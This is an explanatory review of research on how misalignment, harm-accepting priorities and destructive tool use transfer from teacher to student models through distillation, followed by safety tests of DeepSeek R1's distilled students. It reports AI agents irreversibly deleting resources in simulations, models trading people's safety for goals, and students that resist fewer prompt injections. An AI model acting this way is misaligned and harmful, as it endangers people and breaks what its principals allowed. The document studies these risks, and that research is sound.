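In logit distillation, one model can write the answers while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues did this with two versions of Qwen3 14B that they had made misaligned, one with bad medical tutoring and the other with bad summaries about sports. Each row of the table is a student, and the columns show how often it gave misaligned answers to four kinds of question.

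| Source of probabilities | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring model | Medical tutoring model | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring model | Sports summary model | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summary model | Medical tutoring model | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summary model | Sports summary model | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

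Changing the writer of the text moved each rate by at most 5 points, while changing the source of the probabilities moved the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50. The student was therefore misaligned in the same settings as the model whose probabilities it matched.

A harsher test gave the same result. Askin and colleagues took 800 of the harmful examples that had made their students misaligned under ordinary fine-tuning, and trained students to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on the same text. This cut the Llama student's rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 3.3% and the Qwen student's from 70.1% to 0.4%.

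The choice of text greatly affected how much misalignment transferred. In separate tests with Llama 3.1, the starting model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers averaged 83.3%. The researchers trained some students on the 240 everyday prompts and others on 7,500 maths problems.

| Training prompts | Text-only | On-policy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
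| Maths problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

Students given maths answers picked up far less misalignment, even though they trained on more than six times as many answers. On-policy distillation also lost its advantage over text-only distillation. A likely reason is limited coverage, since a maths solution has few points at which a misaligned teacher would prefer a different word, and the teacher's probabilities therefore carry less information about its other behaviour.

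Yet maths did not block the transfer entirely. In another experiment, students matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the dataset's own correct solutions, which no misaligned model had written. They still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions to the same 2,000 problems. There was no control student that learned maths from a clean teacher, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from 6.7% came from the teacher rather than from the training itself.

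The distinction between the model that writes the training text and the model that supplies the probabilities has little practical use for a company that can only collect text from a closed model. It matters more to developers who use logit or on-policy distillation, because even text from a trusted source gives them little protection if an unsafe model scores it.

### A language habit that on-policy distillation did not pass on

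Some traits do not survive on-policy distillation. Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher to answer only in Spanish, then used science questions to distill it into a student half its size. They trained on text written by the teacher and on text written by the student, each with forward and reverse KL. The student mostly kept answering in English when it was trained on its own text with reverse KL, as in the on-policy experiments of Askin and colleagues. It switched almost completely to Spanish under the other three combinations.

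Anyone reading the teacher's replies would notice the Spanish, so this is not a test of hidden transfer. It is still puzzling that such an obvious habit failed to pass when misalignment did. The way each loss adjusts the student's probabilities suggests an answer. With p and q again standing for the teacher's and student's probabilities, the push on the student's logit for token v is

forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

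reverse KL: q(v) × [log(p(v)/q(v)) + KL(q ‖ p)]

Suppose a reply can open with an English word or a Spanish one, and the student gives the Spanish word a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. Forward KL pushes the Spanish word up by 0.99. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.0014, because it multiplies the push by the student's own tiny probability. Now suppose the choice is between a careful word and a careless one, and the student gives the careless word a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.6. Forward KL pushes the careless word up by 0.40 and reverse KL pushes it up by 0.29, so the two losses have similar effects.

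Reverse KL therefore strengthens responses the student already gives fairly often and barely affects those it almost never gives. Misaligned advice could spread through many small changes in the wording of ordinary English, whereas answering in Spanish requires a switch the student hardly ever makes. Piskorz and colleagues add that a teacher given a reply already begun in English will still predict more English, despite its instructions. Neither study tested this explanation on misalignment, and the two used different models and training data. If the explanation is right, on-policy distillation with reverse KL would help against traits the student almost never shows, but not against a gradual decline in the quality of its advice.

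### Replications and the influence of the training setup

The original experiments with misaligned GPT-4.1 teachers are now hard to repeat because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the preference tests on open models but not the misalignment tests. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, found a weaker one in Gemma 3, and saw almost none in Ministral.

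Even within Qwen, the results varied widely. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Qwen originally declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, and training on data from teachers that favoured a politician made it decline less often. This is weak evidence that these students would refuse fewer harmful requests, because they had learned a name to give.

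A model may pick up traits from one kind of training data but not from another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no transfer of preferences through number sequences in Llama 3.1, while Askin and colleagues found substantial misalignment in the same model family after training on filtered answers to everyday prompts. These results do not conflict, because the studies tested different traits as well as different data. However, finding no transfer through numbers is weak evidence about the risk from ordinary text.

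*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also reported that transfer peaked when LoRA's addition to the weights was of intermediate size, and vanished when all the weights were trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* traced the peak to using one learning rate for every size. When the rate was tuned separately for each size, the smallest additions produced the most transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest addition named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced strong transfer, so LoRA is not essential. However, the researchers chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so a typical developer might see less.

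This matters for the safety results because Konig and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both used LoRA with about 1,000 examples. Training all the weights on so little data might have passed on less of the teacher's behavior. When a teacher wrote answers to ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of numbers, LoRA still passed on preferences more strongly than full training did, but nobody in these studies compared the two methods for refusals or misaligned answers.

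Changing the system prompt can also hide what a student has learned. In one test in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with the system prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. Without this training, the model named them in 8.9%. If misalignment depends on the system prompt in the same way, a safety test could miss it by using a different prompt from the one used in training.

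In the experiments by Konig and colleagues and by Askin and colleagues, each student also started from the same base model as its teacher and was the same size, between 7 and 14 billion parameters. A company that distils a frontier model into an unrelated small one meets neither condition, so the transfer ratios and misalignment rates from these experiments cannot be applied to its student.

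## Experiments on decisions and agent actions

Developers also use small models as agents that choose actions and call software tools. A teacher's faults could affect the student's actions even if the student still refuses harmful requests. Two studies from 2026 test this with teachers that differ mainly in one tendency and with training data that doesn't openly show that tendency. Both include students from a different model family than the teacher.

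### Correct answers from teachers with different priorities

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They trained both on 22 unfinished sentences, such as "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

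The researchers tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can switch to routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen3 model took the safer option in 50.6% of such scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%.

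All the versions then answered questions in science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers kept about 6,900 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on one correct answer per question. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, as the teacher. The table shows each student's harm avoidance.

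| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Qwen2.5 | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 to Ministral | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 to Granite | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Mistral Small to Qwen2.5 | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral Small to Ministral | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
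| Mistral Small to Granite | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

With Qwen3 teachers, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 58.7% of the time when its teacher was the harm-avoiding version and 31.0% when its teacher was the harm-accepting version, a gap of 27.7 points. Both students had trained on correct answers to the same questions, so the gap must come from how the teachers worked through them. The gaps in two more training runs were 18.7 and 23.2 points. For the Granite student, the gaps in the three runs were 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 points. The table shows the largest gap for each student, but in every run the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often.

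The table also shows that Granite avoided harm almost 17 percentage points less often after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher than after learning from the original Qwen3 model, which raised its rate to 44.7%. Its rate with the harm-accepting teacher was still slightly higher than before training, so a developer who compared it only with the starting model would have judged that teacher harmless.

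Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker. The gap was 13.6 points in Qwen2.5, 6.0 in Ministral and 0.3 in Granite, although the two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the two Qwen3 teachers (31.4). The cause is unknown, but a shared developer doesn't explain the pattern, since the Mistral teachers influenced Qwen2.5 more than they influenced Ministral.

ManagerBench also includes scenarios in which only property is at risk, and the sensible choice there is usually to pursue the goal. The Qwen2.5 student of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher did so 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. Part of what the first student learned was therefore a more general caution.

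### Decisions can change while refusals do not

The teacher's priorities had no consistent effect on the students' refusals. After training on the Qwen3 answers, Qwen2.5 answered 20.5% of HarmBench requests when its teacher was harm-accepting and 22.0% when its teacher was harm-avoiding. Which teacher led to more answered requests also varied between students and between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But these results are weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the teachers themselves hardly differed in how often they refused. The two Qwen3 versions answered 5.5% and 5.0% of the HarmBench requests.

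The results do show that a refusal test can miss a change in decisions. Qwen2.5 answered only 12.5% of HarmBench requests before distillation, which means the student of the harm-avoiding teacher became less likely to refuse, even as it became more likely to protect people in its decisions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measuring refusals also missed a change in students trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to be evil. After 40,000 sequences, 34% of their answers to open questions were unsafe, compared with 2% for a control, but they remained about as likely to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

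### Where the difference lies in the answers

Tang and Yen also tested whether divergence tokens, the 2% or so of positions where the two teachers would choose different next words, carry the tendency. They excluded these positions from the training loss and compared the results with a control that excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random. The gap was 19.6 points in Qwen2.5, compared with 27.1 in the control, and 9.5 points in Granite, compared with 26.1. These are reductions of 28% and 64%.

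The evidence is stronger for Granite than for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's gap varied between 18.7 and 27.7 points over three ordinary training runs, so a fall to 19.6 in a single run could be mostly chance. Granite's gap fell to 9.5 points, well below the gap in any of its ordinary runs. But more than a third of Granite's gap remained, whereas leaving out divergence tokens mostly stopped transfer in experiments with number sequences.

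None of the 40 most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher concerned harm or safety. The words that best distinguished the teachers were "spread", "how", "rather", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting one, and "hold", "re", "outcome", "held" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. Several of these also appear, in the same or similar form, in the 22 training sentences. For instance, the harm-accepting teacher had learned to "round the risk down", and the harm-avoiding one to "hold the change". Some of the signal may therefore be vocabulary left over from how the researchers built the teachers. A model that came to accept harm through ordinary training might leave fewer such traces, or different ones.

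If the signal lies in word choice, paraphrasing the answers with another model might remove it. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model paraphrase all the Qwen3 answers, then trained students on the results. They took the paraphrasing instruction from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which studied whether preferences pass through a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. The gap between students of the two teachers remained in all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student, ranging from under 4 points to more than 26.

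The paraphrases stayed fairly close to the original wording. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new answer, and about 65% were still divergence tokens there. A freer rewrite might remove more of the signal, but it could also introduce a new one. When Ministral rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5 students ended up 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than their starting model, whichever teacher had written the originals. Ministral was the least harm-avoiding of the three rewriters, so it may have added a tendency of its own.

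The teacher's text is not essential either. In an on-policy version of the experiment, the Qwen2.5 and Granite students wrote their own answers, and the Qwen3 teachers supplied only probabilities. Granite and Qwen3 tokenize text differently, so the researchers split each answer into the smallest pieces that began and ended at a token boundary in both models, then compared the probabilities of those pieces. The table gives harm avoidance, averaged over three training runs.

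| Student | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

The gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points are less than half of the average gaps from training on the teachers' text. On-policy distillation used a much lower learning rate, which the researchers had not tuned, so the smaller gaps don't show that it is safer. Most of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher. The result fits the earlier account that reverse KL mainly strengthens or weakens things the student already does fairly often. Both starting models took the safer option in roughly a quarter to a third of scenarios, so the teacher's probabilities had plenty of existing behaviour to change.

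### From stated choices to tool calls

In ManagerBench, a model picks between two described options. Tang and Yen also ran PropensityBench, in which an agent's proper tool keeps failing as pressure increases, and a second tool would complete the task by harmful means. When the second tool had an openly harmful name, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher used it in 75% of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 31% and 26%.

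These differences are weak evidence. After distillation, the Qwen2.5 students called tools in only 37% and 17% of scenarios, down from 99%, so their apparent restraint was in large part a failure to act at all. The Granite comparison depends on counting unfinished scenarios as safe. If they were counted as failures, the two Granite students would look about the same under five of the six kinds of pressure.

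*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, by Dang, Xie and Younis, studies tool use more directly. The researchers trained a teacher model, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as a file that contained an exploit. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for 60 safe tasks, such as generating a report. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Between 64 and 245 plans remained, depending on the training run.

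The researchers trained a student, starting from the same Llama model, only on those plans. They then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had violated the terms of service, and access to four destructive tools and ten neutral ones. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for its starting model. When the task description implied that deletion was forbidden, for example because of a legal hold, the distilled students chose destruction 0% to 3% of the time, with one exception at 14%.

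In that test the student only wrote a plan. The researchers also built a simulated environment that carried out each tool call and let the agent investigate for up to eight turns. There, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the starting model.

### How much of the effect comes from the plan format

The teacher's plans averaged about 10 words and one tool call, whereas the starting model's averaged about 65 words and three or four calls. A student trained on such short plans may learn to act at once instead of investigating, and some of those actions will be destructive even if the teacher was not biased toward deletion.

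Dang and colleagues used two controls to measure this. For the format-matched control, they trained a teacher on the same 150 tasks but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one, so the teacher might suspend an account instead of deleting it. For the other control, they trained a teacher on random harmless tasks. They then trained students on filtered plans from each teacher in the usual way.

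| Student | Destructive plan | Destructive first action, simulation | Episode ends in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The format-matched control accounts for 5.7 of the 34.3-point increase in destructive plans, about a sixth, and about the same share of the increase in destroyed resources. That leaves 28.6 points for destructive plans and 22.7 for destroyed resources. But the control students, who learned from the reversible-action teacher, chose the reversible option in 83% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1% for the starting model. Because they had learned to avoid deletion, comparing against them may overstate the deleting teacher's effect.

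The random-task control does not have that problem, and it reproduces 44% of the increase in destructive plans. In the simulation, however, both controls stayed close to the starting model on first actions, while the deleting teacher's student was about 20 points above either control. That gap is the best available estimate of how much of the habit transferred.

### Variation between runs, smaller students and a Qwen student

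The rate of destructive plans varied widely between students. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times and got rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, which average 35.5%. They also tried other pairs of models, with the results below.

| Teacher and student | Starting model | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
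| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |

The smaller Llama student acquired the habit in two runs, but in the third its rate fell below the original 3.6%. In the simulation, 40.9% of its episodes ended in destruction, up from 25.0% for its starting model. This was a smaller increase than the 8-billion-parameter student's. The average rate also rose when larger Qwen2.5 models taught copies of themselves, from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

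The only test of transfer between model families in this setting used a Qwen student and the Llama teacher, and its result is inconclusive. The student's average rate rose by 9.3 points, but one run finished well below the starting model. This pair also had no control, and learning from a harmless teacher had raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points on the same test. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence. Its teacher learned to use chmod, a command that changes file permissions, as its first choice. A Qwen student then did the same in 45% of trials, up from none. That test had only 20 tasks, and using chmod is not itself harmful.

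A small change in the data also had a large effect on one student. The researchers asked another language model to look for destructive intentions that the word filter had missed, and it removed one of the 1,200 plans. Retraining without that plan raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. The average over all three runs rose slightly, so the extra check did not reduce transfer. An earlier version of the study, which tested only 20 tasks, reported larger effects. It also reported a difference between small and large teachers that disappeared in the bigger test.

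It is still unclear what in the plans transmits the habit to the student. The actions in these plans were, if anything, milder than those in the control plans, so direct imitation should have made the student more careful. The filter might have revealed something about the habit by changing the mix of tasks the student saw, since it removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. But the habit also transferred in the larger models, where the filter removed little.

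A teacher that had learned to delete things only after a trigger phrase did not measurably pass the habit on to its student. Results for rare backdoor triggers were similar, but this teacher had learned its habit less strongly, so a weaker signal could also explain the result.

### Why tendencies can cross between families here

Granite and Qwen3 have different developers and starting weights, yet Granite acquired much of the teacher's attitude to harm from worked solutions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference could pass between model families even after the training data was filtered. When the training data consisted of number sequences, preferences have mostly passed between families weakly or not at all.

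Blank and colleagues explain this by arguing that a trait has some effects on output that all models share and others that are specific to one model. Any cautious model will tend to mention risks and qualify its conclusions, but how caution shifts its choice of numbers depends on its weights. Worked solutions can carry both kinds of effect, while numbers carry mainly the model-specific kind. The tendency survived when another model reworded the text, which supports this view, because a quirk that only Qwen3 could pick up should be easily lost in rewording.

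Their own test with OLMo and Qwen only partly supports this explanation. As expected, OLMo's vector for a trait didn't help it predict Qwen's numbers. But the vector also made no difference on ordinary text that openly expressed the trait, where it should have helped if the common effects were strong. A single vector may be too crude to capture those effects.

The way researchers measure the traits also exaggerates the contrast. ManagerBench offers two options, so if a student chooses each about half the time, a modest shift in its preferences can change many of its answers. The gap between 31.0% and 58.7% corresponds to roughly a threefold change in the odds of choosing safety. The same change in odds would raise a student's preference for owls from 1% to only about 3%, which a small test could miss.

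The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as another model, such as GPT, and removed every model name from the off-topic data it wrote. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. Animal and plant preferences transferred between model families more weakly and less consistently, but they also grew stronger with more data.

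A trait may also fail to transfer because of how the student is trained. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. They could recover the teacher's trait even from datasets that had not passed it to a student. Some of those students did acquire the trait when the researchers trained only the table that converts tokens into the model's internal numbers. A student's failure to acquire a trait is therefore poor evidence that the data is clean. The experiment doesn't show that a model from another family could acquire the trait, because these students started from the same model as their teacher.

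Some models may be better at passing on traits or at acquiring them. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student could greatly change how much of an animal preference passed between two small models, even when both had the same size and design. Such differences cannot fully explain the harm avoidance results, because Granite learned readily from Qwen3 and Mistral Small influenced Qwen2.5, yet almost nothing passed from Mistral Small to Granite. Each Mistral pairing had only one training run, so it is too early to say whether some pairs of models are reliably resistant.

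## Safety tests of released distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six student models with 1.5 to 70 billion. DeepSeek made the students by text-only distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. Anyone can download the teacher, the students and the original Qwen and Llama models, so researchers can check whether the experimental findings hold for models that people use. The release doesn't include a control student, such as a Llama model that learned to reason from another source. Outside researchers can therefore measure how a student differs from its starting model, but not how much of the difference comes from R1.

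### Which students had refusals to lose

Distillation can only weaken refusals that the starting model already had, and papers differ on which models the R1 students started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists an Instruct model, one with chat and safety training, as the starting point for each of the six students. NVIDIA's page for the 8-billion-parameter student also lists an Instruct model.

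DeepSeek's model card contradicts both. It lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the starting model for the 70B student, but base models for the other five: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 at 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B. The missing "Instruct" is unlikely to be a mistake, because the card's licence notes separately state that the 8B student derives from "Llama3.1-8B-Base".

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, so only the 70B student allows a true comparison of refusals before and after distillation. If the 8B student answers more harmful requests than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DeepSeek's training produced fewer refusals than Meta's did. That difference can help in choosing a model, but it doesn't show that distillation removed any refusals.

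R1 itself produced fairly few refusals for distilled models to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes a filter around its official service. The filter checks each user message against a list of keywords and sends conversations that match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review. On 1,120 risky questions, 8.5% of R1's replies were unsafe with the filter and 25.2% without it. The unfiltered rate was 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.8% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The filter is separate from R1's weights, so someone who downloads R1 or a model distilled from it doesn't get the filter.

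Without the filter, R1 flatly declined only 5.6% of the questions. Another 69% of its replies were safe but engaged with the question and added warnings. These replies resemble the boundary refusals that may have made students of o1-mini less safe, so a student could learn from R1 to discuss dangerous subjects but not learn what to leave out.

### The 70B student against its starting model

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the 70B student, its teacher, its starting model and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model as R1. The table shows the share of cases in which each model behaved safely. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies. The code interpreter tests check whether a model that can run code will do so to carry out an attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker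 hides an instruction in the model's input to override the original task.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% | 38.8% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 82.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 17.9% | 25.4% | 26.1% | 15.4% |
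| Prompt injections resisted | 74.9% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 65.7% |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on every test except jailbreaks, where attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time against the student and 82.1% against Llama 3.3. It fell furthest behind in the code interpreter tests. In one part of AIR-Bench, hate and toxicity, the student beat Llama 3.3 by 11 points, but it trailed by more than 20 points in categories such as security risks. Zhou and colleagues overlook the jailbreak result when they conclude that the student was less safe in all their tests.

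Prompt injections succeeded 39.0% of the time against the student and 25.1% against Llama 3.3. The whole increase came from direct injections, in which the user writes the hostile instruction. Their success rate rose from 16% against Llama 3.3 to 34% against the student. Indirect injections, which arrive in material the model reads, such as a web page, succeeded 58% of the time against both models.

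The student ended within about 1.5 points of R1 on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which suggests that it inherited both a strength and a weakness from R1. Learning to reason at length may also produce these changes, with or without a teacher. A comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check, because the two share a base model and R1's training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. R1 resists more jailbreaks than DeepSeek-V3 but fewer prompt injections, and it does worse in the code interpreter tests. The student differs from Llama 3.3 in the same three ways.

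The AIR-Bench results don't fit this explanation, since R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 and the student scored lower than Llama 3.3. The student also scored lower than R1, its teacher, so simple copying doesn't explain the loss either. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened Llama's earlier safety training. Budathoki and colleagues, among others, have found in controlled experiments that harmless training data can do this with or without a teacher. Separating these causes would require training Llama 3.3 on a similar number of reasoning examples that R1 didn't write.

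The improvement on jailbreaks also depends on whether users can see the model's reasoning. R1 and its students write out their reasoning before they answer, and Zhou and colleagues found cases in which a model worked through an attack in its reasoning and then refused to describe it. In one case, a model asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' networks considered phishing and compromised suppliers before it apologised. When the researchers judged the reasoning alone, only 15.3% of it was safe under jailbreaks, below the 17.9% for Llama 3.3's answers. A company that hides the reasoning from users might keep the benefit, but anyone who downloads the model can read all of the reasoning.

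A compliance rate also doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. On AIR-Bench questions that both models answered unsafely, two automated graders rated the student's answers as more helpful than Llama 3.3's. In the phishing conversations, another grader gave the student 1.96 out of 5 for skill at manipulation, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1. So even where distillation hardly changes how often a model refuses, the ability it adds could make the model's harmful answers more serious.

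### Six sizes in Chinese

The six students differ widely in size, so they might show whether smaller models lose more safety. Zhang and colleagues work at China Unicom, a telecommunications company that also made safety-tuned versions of the students. They used a Chinese benchmark with two parts. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about whether material is discriminatory, illegal or otherwise risky. In the other, it replies to risky questions that it should refuse. Each pair in the table gives the figure for the Instruct model of the same size and family, then the figure for the R1 student.

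| Student | Recognised risky content | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% / 54.4% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 15.8% / 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% / 66.5% | 64.2% / 60.5% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% / 76.5% | 60.7% / 59.4% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% / 81.9% | 63.9% / 59.4% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% / 82.1% | 63.7% / 62.9% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
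| Llama 70B | 87.4% / 82.6% | 52.5% / 55.1% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to distillation and conclude that it generally harmed safety. However, the first figure describes the starting model for only one of the six students, the 70B, so only that row is a real before-and-after comparison. After distillation, that student recognised risky content less often, but it refused slightly more risky questions and gave half as many harmful replies.

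The smaller students' rates of harmful replies are also evidence against the paper's conclusion. The six students averaged 3.1%, compared with 5.6% for their Instruct counterparts. Only the 14B and 32B students had a higher rate than their counterparts, and the percentages imply that this amounts to six and four replies out of about 463. The students did worse on a stricter task, which required refusing while also guiding the user towards something constructive. They averaged 50.7% on it, compared with 55.6% for the Instruct models.

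Discrimination was the students' clearest weakness. Every student recognised it less often than the corresponding Instruct model, by 25 points at 7B, and refused fewer discriminatory requests.

These tests give no sign that smaller students lose more safety. The 14B student fell furthest behind its Instruct counterpart in recognising risky content, while the 1.5B and 8B students did better than theirs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models had little safety knowledge to begin with and that the Llama models had seen little Chinese, so Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data may have helped them. If so, part of the apparent safety gain comes from better Chinese.

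The students also differ in ways other than size. The two smallest began from models specialised in mathematics, the 8B and 70B students belong to a different family from the rest, and the largest began from a model that had already had safety training. Two pairs avoid most of these differences. Among the mathematics models, the 7B student gave harmful replies 3.0% of the time, against 7.1% for the 1.5B student. Among the general Qwen models, the 32B student's rate was 0.4 points lower than the 14B student's. Larger models might also do better without distillation. When each student was compared with its Instruct counterpart at recognising risky content, the smaller one came out ahead in the mathematics pair and further behind in the general pair.

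These results don't show whether smaller students are easier to jailbreak, because Zhou and colleagues ran their jailbreaks only on the 70B student. To isolate the effect of size, researchers could take models of several sizes from one family, all with the same safety training, train them on the same distillation data, and run the same jailbreaks on each model before and after distillation.

### Refusals that depend on one sentence

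Five of the students began without safety training, but they may already have had some ability to recognise harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The researchers trained each probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in a base model, then applied it unchanged to the R1 student and the Instruct model built on that base. Accuracy stayed similar in all four model families tested.

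This suggests that distillation preserves much of the information about harm, as researchers have found for ordinary fine-tuning. The probes worked even when the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated between the two models. A large shift in this direction, like the ones Budathoki and colleagues measured, is therefore weak evidence that a student model has lost this information. But some of the probes' success may come from detecting alarming words. On one of the two test sets, they did little better than a classifier given only the text, and they often failed on harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

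A student that recognises a harmful request must still refuse it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for the point in a model's reasoning where it decides whether to refuse. They studied the 7B and 8B R1 students, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each model generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each piece. For some prompts, a model refused after one piece of reasoning and complied after another, but it behaved almost identically in the five answers that followed each piece.

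The researchers chose 32 such prompts for each of two models, the 8B R1 student and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each piece of reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model finish it ten times from every cut. The outcome settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B but early in the R1 student, often after a single sentence.

One prompt was a request for ways to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. The student refused in all 15 attempts when its reasoning opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". When its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the student's average score was 0.98 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The 7B student scored 0.13 and 1.00 after the same two openings.

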